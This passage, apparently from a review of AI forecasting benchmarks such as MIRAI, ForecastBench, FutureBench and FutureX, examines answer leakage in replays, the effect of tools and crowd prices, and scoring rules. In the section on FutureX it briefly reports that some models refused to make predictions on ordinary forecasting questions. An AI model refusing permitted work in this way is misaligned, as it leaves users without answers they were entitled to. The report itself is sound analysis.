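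A more serious objection is that the filter uses the correct answer to decide which articles reveal it. One question asked whether the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for best picture. Two days before the announcement, the magazine *Variety* published its predictions and included the film. The filter blocked the article for strongly implying the answer, which was yes. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would probably have passed. Such a filter tends to remove forecasts that turned out right and keep those that turned out wrong, which makes the task harder than it was for anyone at the time.

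Wang and colleagues designed their own benchmark, FABench, to avoid this. It has 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026. Half of each agent's search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, and the other half come from the live web. A language model screens the live pages. It is not given the question or the answer, and it checks only whether the text was public before July. It withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed. When the team had it recheck a sample of 3,087 pages with more effort, 14 pages that had passed the first time appeared to contain later information.

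The design also allows a check for remaining leaks. The archive cannot contain anything from after 1 July, so if the filter let many answers through, agents with web access would clearly outscore agents with only the archive. Eight models were tested both ways, and all did slightly better with the web, by an average of 0.9 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% earn 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. Some of that lead must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks, such as company announcements. The check is not conclusive, because leaks could have offset a weakness in the web search, but it is better evidence than most replays offer.

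Leaks through the choice of questions are harder to remove. Suppose a replay in 2026 includes only questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The answer must be yes, since a no could not be known before 2030. Wang and colleagues criticise *Hindcast*, another replay from 2026, for a subtler version of this problem. *Hindcast* keeps only prediction-market questions for which earlier posts on the discussion site Reddit strongly supported the side that later won, so a system that follows the posts will do well. FABench has the problem too, because some of the agents that wrote its first questions could see the outcomes.

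### Whether replay scores match live ones

A flawed replay could still be useful if systems that do well in it also do well on live questions. The Shanghai team compared its filtered scores on the 61 old questions with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That number is based on 11 points from only five methods, three of which the team ran three times each. Four of the five methods used the same model, GPT-5.4, in different ways: once per question, several times with a majority vote (in two versions), and in the team's own system of cooperating agents. The fifth was Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest filtered score. The result suggests that a filtered replay can distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one, and perhaps a simple agent from an elaborate one. It gives little evidence about whether a replay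 would correctly rank ten leading models from different companies, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know.

A correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the filter removes useful evidence, every system may score ten points too low while the ranking stays the same. That error matters to anyone who wants to know how good the forecasts are, but not to a developer choosing between two versions of a system.

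Wang and colleagues did not compare their replay with live scores, but they plan to use the same process to supply new question sets for a live leaderboard. The subtitle of *ForecastGym* (2026), published in November, also describes a benchmark that is both live and replayable. Combining live and replayed testing would allow a more direct test than the one from Shanghai. A system would answer a set of questions before the events, and again months later with the outcomes hidden. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the replay.

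## What the system may consult: databases, news, web search and crowd prices

In the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). The same model with the same instructions scored 0.122 when the prompt also included the crowd price, the probability implied by a prediction market or a forecasting site's users. On MIRAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored from 3.5 to 29.6 out of 100, depending on what it could look up. A score therefore measures the whole system, including its instructions, tools and information. The four benchmarks differ in which parts of the system they keep the same for everyone.

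| Benchmark | Same for every system | Differs between systems |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | Database, functions for searching it, instructions | Model, access to news or event records, form of the code |
| ForecastBench, baseline board | Standard prompts, latest data value, no crowd price, no tools | Model |
| ForecastBench, tournament board | Question, with a crowd price or data value ten days old | Everything else |
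| FutureBench | Agent program, search engine, page reader | Model, in the first results |
| FutureX | Question, starting time, 30-minute limit | Model, search engine, agent program |

### A closed database

MIRAI's agents work with 59,161 distinct events and 296,630 news articles, which they search by writing Python code. One function lists the events between two countries in a given period, a second returns headlines, and a third opens an article. Another takes a description in ordinary words and returns the five CAMEO codes that fit it best.

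The agent follows a common design called ReAct, which repeats three steps. It first thinks by writing down what it knows and what to look up next. Then it acts by writing code. Finally it observes the code's output or error message. The thoughts, code and output stay in its memory for the next round, and it stops when it is confident enough to answer. In one example, the agent plans to list recent events between the two countries and then check the related news.

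Ye and colleagues did an ablation, removing parts of this set-up one at a time to see which ones matter. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran all 705 queries five times. The table gives the average F1 score for the detailed codes, which is out of 100 and falls when an answer leaves out correct codes or includes wrong ones.

| What GPT-3.5 Turbo could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| No tools, immediate answer | 3.5 |
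| No tools, reasoning step by step | 10.5 |
| News only | 5.4 |
| Event records only | 26.9 |
| Both, one function call at a time | 29.6 |
| Both, with longer programs | 12.6 |

Most of the gain came from event records. With news alone, the agent scored lower than it did with step-by-step reasoning and no tools. Ye and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail and very long texts. Another likely reason is that the event records are written in the codes that the answer requires. An agent that sees Australia accusing China several times in a month can repeat that code, while an agent reading articles has to guess how GDELT would classify the events. A useful comparison would be a rule that repeats each country pair's most frequent recent codes. If that rule scored close to 27, the agent would be learning little from the event records beyond what usually happens.

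Adding news to the event records raised the score by 2.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.7 between runs, so the news may not have helped. Ye and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4o answered correctly more often after opening a full article than after reading only headlines. Full articles may be useful, or the questions on which it found a promising article may have been easier.

In their introduction, Ye and colleagues credit the 29.6 score to GPT-4o, but their results section shows it belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested GPT-4o only in a separate comparison on 100 queries, with all the tools and up to 20 tool calls per query. They also used that comparison to test whether models benefit from writing longer programs, with loops and outside libraries, instead of calling one function at a time.

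| Model | One function at a time | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that longer programs help strong models and hurt weak ones. The scores support only the second claim, since GPT-4 Turbo lost a little and GPT-4o gained 0.2 points, far less than the variation between its runs. The most frequent errors were invalid dates and references to attributes that don't exist, and GPT-4o made the fewest errors. MIRAI was therefore partly a programming test in 2024, but models have become much better programmers since, so a comparison today would probably show a smaller penalty for longer programs.

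Asking a model several times can also change its score. When Ye and colleagues took the best of ten answers to each query, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 33.9, higher than GPT-4o scored with single answers. Nobody could do this in a real forecast, because picking the best answer requires knowing the outcome. Scores also rose with the number of answers under a fairer method, which kept only the codes that appeared more than twice.

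### Prompts, news and crowd prices in 2024

ForecastBench began with a similar experiment, in which Karger and colleagues compared seven set-ups on 17 models, with no further training. The simplest prompt asked for a probability straight away. A longer "scratchpad" prompt, taken from Halawi and colleagues' system, gave the model a procedure, such as first rephrasing the question to make sure it had understood. In the news version, the model wrote queries for a news service, threw out irrelevant articles and summarised the rest before forecasting.

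Three more set-ups repeated these with a freeze value added. For a market question, this is the crowd price on the day the organisers created the question set. For a dataset question, it is a relevant current figure, such as a chess player's rating when the question is whether that rating will rise. The seventh set-up combined nine forecasts from three models, each using three prompts written by superforecasters.

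Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement from 0.136 to 0.122 came entirely from the market questions, where its score improved from 0.133 to 0.107, while its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times. These figures are for the 200 questions that people also answered, of which only 76 were market questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, all the best model scores on those questions came from prompts with freeze values.

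On the full set of 1,000 questions, three models did worse when they received news in addition to the freeze value and the scratchpad prompt.

| Model | Freeze value | Freeze value and news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.139 |

This is surprising, because a model whose training data ends months before the forecast should benefit from news published since then.

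### Why better search changed the result

Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the searches were poor. In Karger and colleagues' set-up, the model wrote its queries in advance and could not follow up on what it found. Alur and colleagues compared this method with an agent that reads the first results before deciding what to search for next. They tested both with two unnamed commercial search services on questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round.

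Without search, their forecaster scored 0.1230. Fixed queries to the weaker service gave 0.1217, which is barely better. An agent scored 0.1182 with the same service and 0.1140 with the better service and the firm's own collection of news. Both the search method and the quality of the source mattered, so a poor combination of the two could easily make news look useless.

Their other explanation is that crowd prices already reflect the news, so a model that has the price gains less from searching. They tested this on the market questions alone, blocking the largest prediction market sites so the agent could not find the price itself.

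| | No search | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| **No crowd price** | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| **Crowd price in the prompt** | 0.103 | 0.075 |

These numbers don't support the explanation very well. Searching improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so the price replaced only a little of the benefit of searching. Poor searching therefore seems the better explanation for the 2024 result.

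The size of the gain is uncertain because it was measured on 76 questions. The experiment also replayed events from the previous year, so some search results may have revealed outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% did. They also forecast on markets that were still open, where search results could not reveal outcomes, and report that these forecasts supported their conclusions.

Other experiments had similar results. Karkar and Chopra's models gained nothing on average from news snippets chosen for them in advance, while the FutureSim agent, which did its own searches, did clearly better with daily news than without it. Models seem to benefit much more from news they can look for and question than from a fixed set of articles.

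### ForecastBench's two boards

If tools and prices matter this much, a single ranking that mixes models with elaborate systems is hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore split its leaderboard in two in October 2025. The baseline board is for models as their makers release them, without tools, further training or crowd prices. The tournament board is for the most accurate forecasts anyone can produce by any method.

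The Institute runs models for both boards with either the direct or the scratchpad prompt. On both boards, the prompt for a dataset question includes the latest value, so a model doesn't have to know the current inflation rate, for example. For market questions, only the tournament prompts include the crowd price. Bastani and colleagues explained when they introduced the boards that neither prompt includes news, so these runs probably understate what the models could do.

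The tournament board also accepts outside systems. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, teams may give their models any information they like and don't have to publish their code. The board is therefore useful for finding out how accurate AI forecasts can be, but readers often can't tell whether one system did better than another because of its model, searches or prompts.

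The Institute's own runs show how much the crowd price helps, because the same models answer the same questions with and without it. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs of forecasts on market questions, from 30 runs. ForecastBench now reports scores on the Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI describes it, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Scores improved with the price in 29 of the 30 runs, and the median gain was about 16 points.

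Even so, the boundary between the boards is not perfectly clear. The price in the prompt is about ten days old when forecasts are due, and a system with web access can look up a newer one. Bastani and colleagues point out that models may increasingly do this without being told to. A model that does so would have the price even on a board meant to exclude it.

In August 2026 Dominus reported that the Institute planned to retire the baseline board. A practical reason to do so is that people now mostly use models with search and other tools, so a test without them reveals little about ordinary use. But if nothing replaces the board, it will be harder to track how well models judge one-off events on their own, because nearly every score on market questions will include help from the crowd.

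According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the company Cassi AI's system, which led the tournament in July 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model studies their reasoning and produces the final probability. Torchcast, whose three entries led an early ranking based only on dataset questions, says it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones.

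Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If this rough estimate is right, the extra searching, combining and training in specialised systems improves forecasts about as much as half a year of progress in the underlying models. This suggests that a team with an excellent pipeline but an old model will soon fall behind one that uses a newer model, even with a simple pipeline.

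### FutureBench's three levels

Together AI designed FutureBench to answer the question that a tournament can't, which is what each part of a system contributes. Its plan has three levels, and on each of them one part changes while the others stay the same:

- Level 1 changes the agent framework, the program that runs the model and its tools. An example is LangChain against CrewAI, both with GPT-4 and the same search engine.
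- Level 2 changes the tools, such as the search engines Tavily, Google and Bing, or compares a system that has tools with one that has none.
- Level 3 changes the model, for example DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4.

In the first results, every agent ran on one framework, SmolAgents, with Tavily for searching and a simple program for reading web pages. Together AI compared different models in this set-up and also ran models without internet access. It reported that agents did better than models alone, as it had expected, and that stronger models gave more stable predictions. These results bear on Level 3 and the simplest form of Level 2, but they don't compare frameworks or show whether Tavily is better than Google.

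Together AI also described how two other agents answered whether US inflation would reach 2.6% in June 2025, a question Claude 3.7 got wrong after eleven searches. GPT-4.1 looked mainly for professional forecasts, found none as high as 2.6%, and also answered no. DeepSeek-V3 ran three searches, put the current rate between 2.4% and 2.8%, and gave weight to the effect of new tariffs on prices. It correctly answered yes, although its research was the least careful of the three.

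One question can't show that three searches are better than eleven, or that tariffs deserved more weight. Claude's reasoning looks sensible given what it found, and a forecaster who reasons well will still be wrong fairly often on a question this close. But the example shows how models with the same tools can predict from different evidence, because they chose different searches.

Claude was the only model that tried to open the website of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the inflation figures. It failed because Together AI doesn't let agents read government sites. Claude found the latest figure elsewhere, so the rule may have done little harm here. But on a benchmark with many questions about official statistics, such a rule could hide the advantage of a model that tends to check the original source.

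Thorough research also costs more, because each page an agent opens stays in its context and the model processes the whole context again at every later step. Claude tended to open many pages, which made it expensive to test.

### FutureX's 25 systems

While FutureBench tries to isolate the parts of a system, FutureX mostly compares finished products. Zeng and colleagues tested 25 systems between 20 July and 3 August 2025, in four classes:

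- eight models without any tools, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1;
- seven commercial models with built-in reasoning and search, including Grok-4 and OpenAI's o4-mini;
- eight combinations of an open-source research agent with a model, six using SmolAgent and two using AgentOrchestra;
- two commercial "deep research" products, from Google and ByteDance, which spend longer gathering information.

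Grok-4 had the highest overall score, followed by Google's Deep Research, o4-mini with search and ByteDance's Doubao with search. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date. The differences between question types are more informative because they show where search mattered.

FutureX has four difficulty levels. On Level 1, a system chooses from a few options, such as whether the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum will rise or fall on a given day. On Level 2, it must pick all the correct answers from a longer list. Level 3 questions have no options and are about things that change slowly, such as the ten best-rated films on a Chinese ticket site. Level 4 questions are about quantities that change a lot, such as the value of one day's share purchases through a trading link between Shanghai and Hong Kong.

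Models without search did well on the two easier levels. The best of them, a version of Doubao, beat several search agents and both deep research products. Zeng and colleagues suggest that general knowledge and simple reasoning may be enough to get about 60% right when the options are given, and that the search agents of the time were not good enough to do much better. ByteDance makes both Doubao and FutureX, so an independent replication would be useful, although nothing in the scoring of these levels obviously favours one company's model.

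Search was close to essential on Level 3, where systems that had it did much better, since a model that can't see the current list of films has little chance of naming next week's. Search was also necessary on Level 4, but most systems failed there, and even the strongest often scored nothing. Zeng and colleagues conclude that search is not enough for these questions. That seems right, because knowing yesterday's trading volume gives only a rough idea of tomorrow's.

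It's less clear how much searching a system should do. Zeng and colleagues link Grok-4's success to its searches, and it made more of them than any other system whose searches they could count. It still usually finished in under five minutes, compared with about half an hour for Google's Deep Research. Elsewhere they praise it for needing fewer searches than its rivals, which contradicts their own count. ByteDance's deep research product also searched much more than the ordinary version of Doubao, yet only the ordinary version was among the top four, so the number of searches alone doesn't determine the score.

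The SmolAgent results allow a cleaner comparison because all six models used the same agent program. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the initial research plans with the models' names hidden. It gave the highest grades to its own plans and GPT-4.1's, which named specialised sources and specific risks. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, suggested looking at social media. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes wrote its final answer into the plan before searching for anything.

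On Levels 1 and 2, scores were higher when agents made more tool calls, used more reliable sources and planned more thoroughly, and lower when the main agent reasoned for longer. Zeng and colleagues advise developers to keep the agent's history short because they think a long one adds noise. But agents may also reason longer about harder questions, in which case shortening the history would not help.

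Zeng and colleagues could not test Claude or OpenAI's deep research product because of company policies and unreliable connections. They left out several OpenAI reasoning models without search because these often refused to make predictions. AgentOrchestra was so slow that it answered only the two easier levels and has no overall score. The classes therefore contain different models, so a difference between two class averages may come from the models as much as from the search tools.

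## Answer formats and scoring rules

All four benchmarks require answers that a program can score. ForecastBench takes a probability, MIRAI a list of event codes, FutureBench an outcome, and FutureX an option, a ranking or a number. The format limits what a forecaster can express, and the answer that scores best under the scoring rule is not always the forecaster's actual estimate.

### Probabilities

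ForecastBench uses the Brier score, on which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. For a belief p and a forecast f, the expected score is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by their chances:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier score only by reporting their true belief, so Karger and colleagues call the score strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 100% scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. Reporting 70% lowers the expected score to 0.21.

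Unfounded confidence worsens the score even more. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, random answers to ForecastBench questions scored 0.336, close to the one third expected for probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1.

The Brier score squares errors, so small ones barely change it. A forecaster who gives 5% to an event with a 1% chance scores, on average, only 0.0016 worse than one who gives 1%. The crowd is at least 95% sure of the answer on half of ForecastBench's market questions, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a system can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, separates such forecasts more sharply, but it gives an infinite penalty for a single forecast of 0% on an event that happens.

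Some market questions in ForecastBench stay open for years, and the benchmark scores forecasts on them before they resolve, using the previous day's crowd price in place of the outcome. A forecast of 70% against a price of 60% scores 0.01. If the crowd's 60% is right, the expected final score is 0.25, so forecasts look much better on open questions than on resolved ones. Karger and colleagues justify the method by arguing that crowd prices approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. But a forecaster who thinks the crowd is wrong and will stay wrong for a while gets a better provisional score by predicting the price instead of the event.

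### Lists of event codes

In MIRAI, the agent answers with a list of two-digit categories and the three-digit codes that belong to each. Ye and colleagues compare this list with the recorded codes using three measures. Precision is the share of predicted codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the agent predicted. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

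Suppose that one day a country made a pessimistic comment about another (012), appealed to it for material aid (023) and expressed an intent to meet (036). The agent predicted 036 and 011 (declining to comment). One of its two codes is correct, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the three correct codes, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.40. In the two-digit categories, its predictions become 01 and 03, which are both correct, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. Confusing a pessimistic comment with a refusal to comment therefore does not lower the two-digit score, but it lowers the three-digit score as much as any other wrong code would.

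F1 ignores the agent's confidence, and listing codes that are probably wrong often raises the expected score. If an agent expects exactly one of five codes to be correct, all equally likely, it scores 0.20 on average by listing one and 0.33 by listing all five. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 Turbo with all the tools found 51.0% of the correct detailed codes on average, but only 28.7% of the codes it listed were correct.

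Ye and colleagues also measure whether the agent got the general tone right. They sort the codes into two classes, conflict and cooperation, and then into four by separating words from material actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares of the classes:

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

Here P(i) is the share of recorded codes in class i, and Q(i) is the share of predicted codes in that class. A lower D is better, and D is zero when the shares are the same. If three quarters of the recorded codes are cooperative and the agent predicts an even split, D is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.13.

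If the agent predicts only cooperation, however, the conflict term divides by zero and the divergence becomes infinite. The published averages are finite, so the scoring program presumably replaces zero with a small number, and the results depend heavily on that number. When the prediction includes every class that occurred, the divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the number of predicted codes, about 2.3 for ten codes, but the best average over the four classes was 5.9. The divergence therefore probably depends mainly on how often an agent left out a whole class, and F1 is easier to interpret.

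### Choosing from options

FutureBench has the simplest scoring rule. Together AI ranks systems by accuracy, the share of questions they get right. An agent must also follow a strict answer format, so a small model can lose points for formatting errors unrelated to its forecasting.

Level 1 of FutureX is scored the same way, with 1 point for the correct option and none for any other. Each question has fewer than four options, so luck helps a lot. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports that in three rounds in September 2026, random answers earned 39% on Level 1 and 20% on Level 2, where a question can have several correct options.

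The FutureX paper gives two incompatible scoring rules for Level 2. Its formula is F1, as in MIRAI, but elsewhere it describes a rule under which omitting a correct option halves the score and choosing any wrong option reduces it to zero. If the correct options are A and C, an answer of A, B and C scores 0.8 under F1 and zero under the other rule.

| Answer | F1 formula | Description in the text |
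|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0 |

A system scored with the F1 formula should often include an option it is unsure about, but under the stricter description it should usually leave that option out. The September 2026 rounds used F1, so developers should probably plan for it.

### Rankings and numbers

FutureX gives partial credit for nearly correct answers to its open-ended questions. A predicted ranking scores 1 if every item is in its correct place. Otherwise, it scores 0.8 times the share of the correct items it contains, regardless of order.

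For a question about the five most popular saloon cars on Dongchedi, naming the right five in the wrong order scores 0.80, whether the system swapped two neighbours or reversed the whole list. Naming four of the five scores 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, even if all four are in the right place. Order therefore matters only when all the items are correct. Copying the current list is a strong strategy for rankings that change slowly. If one film in a top ten changes, the old list still scores 0.72.

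For numbers, Zeng and colleagues measure the error against the recent variation of the quantity itself:

score = max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²)

Y is the true value, Ŷ is the forecast, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. If Y is 100 and σ is 4, a forecast of 98 is off by half a standard deviation and scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Forecasts of 104 and 105 both score 0 because they are off by at least one standard deviation.

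This allows for some quantities being harder to predict than others. An error of 2% is poor for an exchange rate and excellent for the daily turnover of a stock market. The rule is still strict enough that a good forecaster will get many zeros. Suppose a price moves up or down at random by a similar amount each day, and σ comes from the week before the forecast. The best possible forecast is then the latest price, which scores about 0.5 on average for the next day and about 0.2 for a week ahead.

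Other benchmarks use more generous rules. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes FutureWorld, a live benchmark with 50 new questions a day. Its scoring rule has the same form as FutureX's but allows an error of up to three standard deviations. *FutureX-Pro* uses the percentage error instead of the standard deviation. In finance, the score falls steadily to zero at an error of 5%. In public health and natural disasters, the limit is 5% or 10%, depending on how much the quantity varies. The table shows how each rule scores the same two forecasts of a true value of 100, with a standard deviation of 4 where the rule needs one.

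| Rule | Forecast of 98 | Forecast of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| FutureX | 0.75 | 0 |
| FutureWorld | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| *FutureX-Pro*, finance | 0.60 | 0 |
| *FutureX-Pro*, health, 10% limit | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A system that always forecast 105 would score very poorly on FutureX and quite well on FutureWorld. Readers therefore need to know each benchmark's scoring rules to compare scores on numerical questions.

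FutureX's formula also fails for a quantity that stayed the same all week, because σ is then zero. FutureWorld adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and it leaves out questions whose past values it can't recover.

### Weights and missing answers

FutureX combines the four levels into one score, in which Level 1 counts for 10%, Level 2 for 20%, Level 3 for 30% and Level 4 for 40%. The official scorer still used these weights in March 2026. Wei and colleagues' agent, Milkyway, which reconsiders each question several times before the deadline, scored 71.43, 82.26, 63.05 and 45.85 on the four levels that month. Its overall score was

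0.1 × 71.43 + 0.2 × 82.26 + 0.3 × 63.05 + 0.4 × 45.85 = 60.85

Zeng and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that the two easier levels don't distinguish well between models. This is reasonable, but hard questions aren't necessarily informative. Level 4 questions are about volatile quantities, where even a very good forecast often scores zero, so luck matters a great deal in the level with the largest weight. Ten extra points on Level 4 add four points to the overall score, compared with one for Level 1.

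ForecastBench requires a forecast for every question and fills in any that are missing. It uses the crowd price on the due date for market questions and 50% for dataset questions. Karger and colleagues admit that some people may find the crowd price too generous, but they didn't want to reward teams for collecting prices from the market sites. Under this rule, a model that forecasts worse than the crowd would improve its score by skipping every market question. Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question, so the rule didn't affect them.

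FutureX instead averages over the questions a system did answer. To test the effect of missing answers, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 events, removed between 1% and 20% of them at random, and recalculated the average. The removals made the scores vary only slightly more, so the team accepted missing answers.

In practice, missing answers are not random, because systems tend to refuse the questions they find hardest. How refusals are scored can therefore change the rankings. On the public health questions in *FutureX-Pro*, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused nearly 60% and GPT-5 refused none. GPT-5 was among the leaders when refusals counted as failures, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 came first and second when only answered questions counted. Both rankings are valid, since the first measures how useful a system is across all the questions and the second how reliable it is when it answers.

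### One belief under four rules

The table shows the best answer on each benchmark, and its average result, for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance that one country will accuse another of something tomorrow, and for one who is 95% sure. MIRAI asks for a list of event codes, so the example also assumes that one other event is certain and that nothing else will occur. At 70%, listing both codes gives an F1 of 1 if the accusation comes and 0.67 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.90. Listing only the certain code gives an average of 0.77, so the forecaster should include the accusation.

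| Benchmark | Best answer at 70% | Average result | Best answer at 95% | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 70% | Brier score 0.21 | 95% | Brier score 0.05 |
| MIRAI | List both codes | F1 0.90 | List both codes | F1 0.98 |
| FutureBench | Yes | 70% right | Yes | 95% right |
| FutureX, Level 1 | Yes | 70% right | Yes | 95% right |

The two forecasters give different answers to this question only on ForecastBench. On the other three benchmarks, they give the same answer and get the same mark.

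The same thing happens with FutureX's numerical questions. Suppose a figure has a 70% chance of being 100 and a 30% chance of being 110, and σ is 4. A forecast of 100 earns 0.70 on average. A forecast of 103, the weighted average of the two values, earns only 0.31 because it isn't close enough to either. A system therefore scores better by answering 100 and leaving out the chance of 110, even though that chance could matter to a company planning its stock.

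### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this. If 70 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster that gives each event 70% and one that gives each 95% are both 70% accurate, because both count as answering yes every time. The first has a Brier score of 0.21. The second has 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50%.

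Calibration alone isn't enough either. Suppose that half of those events had a 95% chance and the other half 45%. A forecaster who gives 70% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but one who gives 95% to the first half and 45% to the second would score 0.15 instead of 0.21. The Brier score rewards both calibration and separating likely events from unlikely ones, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved.

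Accuracy and the Brier score also give conflicting results on real questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports both for 126 Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. The team trained its own fairly small forecasting model, DeepForecaster, in two versions, PPO and GRPO.

| System | Correct answers out of 126 | Brier score |
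|---|---|---|
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 97 | 0.147 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 97 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6 | 88 | 0.221 |

The two versions of DeepForecaster got the same number of questions right, and so did GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6, but their Brier scores differ. DeepSeek V4 Flash had more correct answers than Kimi K2.6 but a worse Brier score, so it was probably too confident when it was wrong. With 126 questions, some of these differences could be luck. When highly confident, DeepForecaster-PPO was right more often than GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6.

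FutureX can't provide this kind of evidence because its answers don't include probabilities. MiroMind's *Futurex-Online*, a guide to running the MiroFlow agent on the benchmark, covers 61 questions that resolved around 21 September 2025, each of which the agent had to answer with yes, no or a letter.

Asking for probabilities isn't enough unless the scoring rule is also proper. The retail questions in *FutureX-Pro* come in three versions. In one, the system gives a single sales figure. In another, it gives its three likeliest figures with probabilities, and in the third it gives every plausible figure with a probability. For the two versions with probabilities, the score is

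Σ pᵢ × S(vᵢ, y)

where pᵢ is the probability of the value vᵢ, and S is the mark that this value would earn as a single answer when the true figure is y. Suppose a system thinks that a product will have sold either 500 units, with a probability of 70%, or 600. If it reports these probabilities honestly, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. If it puts 100% on 500, it earns 0.70. The rule rewards the exaggeration that the Brier score punishes.

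Most models scored higher when they gave several values than when they gave one, which *FutureX-Pro* takes as a sign of strong calibration. But the score is a weighted average of the marks for the individual values. If a model includes its single answer among them, the average can be higher only when the alternatives did better than that answer. This suggests that the models were poor at choosing one value, and isn't evidence that their probabilities were right. The probabilities also depended somewhat on the prompt. The models' top probability rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on average when the example in the prompt gave its top value 90% instead of 50%.

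A scoring rule based on outcomes cannot determine from one question whether a forecast was well reasoned. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports a hand check of 150 forecasting runs on 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstating the evidence. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The paper's conclusion that outcomes cannot reveal such errors seems too strong, because 30 questions are too few to detect a moderate difference, and bad reasoning should reduce accuracy over enough questions. The result does support scoring the reasoning separately, which is how the team trained DeepForecaster.

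### What open-ended questions add

Right-or-wrong marking and point forecasts lose a lot of information, but one reason to use them is that guessing scores almost nothing on open-ended questions. A random number, for example, is hardly ever within a standard deviation of the stock market's turnover. Open-ended questions also test whether the system can work out a sensible range for itself, because they contain no threshold as a hint.

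They also expose mistakes that a yes-or-no question can hide. Wei and colleagues describe a FutureWorld question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, where the correct figure was 4.48. Milkyway answered 5.24, while two simplified versions of the agent answered 27.18 and 27.30 because they had found the wrong statistic. If the question had been whether the figure would exceed 4, all three would have been right.

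In Metaculus's first four tournaments for forecasting bots, held in 2024 and 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters tended to beat the ten best bots by more on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions. The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, so the later addition of other formats may partly explain why the professionals' lead grew. Those bots are now old, but the result suggests that a system that is good at yes-or-no questions may not be equally good at numeric ones.

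Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench, which had only yes-or-no questions in April 2026. Most of Good Judgment's work for clients involves several possible outcomes or a continuous quantity, for which a single probability isn't enough.

### Quantile questions

ForecastBench's planned quantile questions would let models answer with open-ended numbers and express their uncertainty. Forecasting tournaments usually divide the range of a quantity into bins and ask for the probability of each bin, as *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* explains. The alternative is to ask for quantiles. If a forecaster's 10% quantile for a figure is 94, it believes there is a 10% chance that the result will be below 94. Its 50% quantile is the value it thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.

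Quantile forecasts are usually scored with the pinball loss, where lower is better. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, or 0.1 for every unit by which it falls below. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is 10%, so the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true 90% quantile. This makes the rule proper, like the Brier score.

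Suppose the outcome is 100, and three forecasters give their 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.
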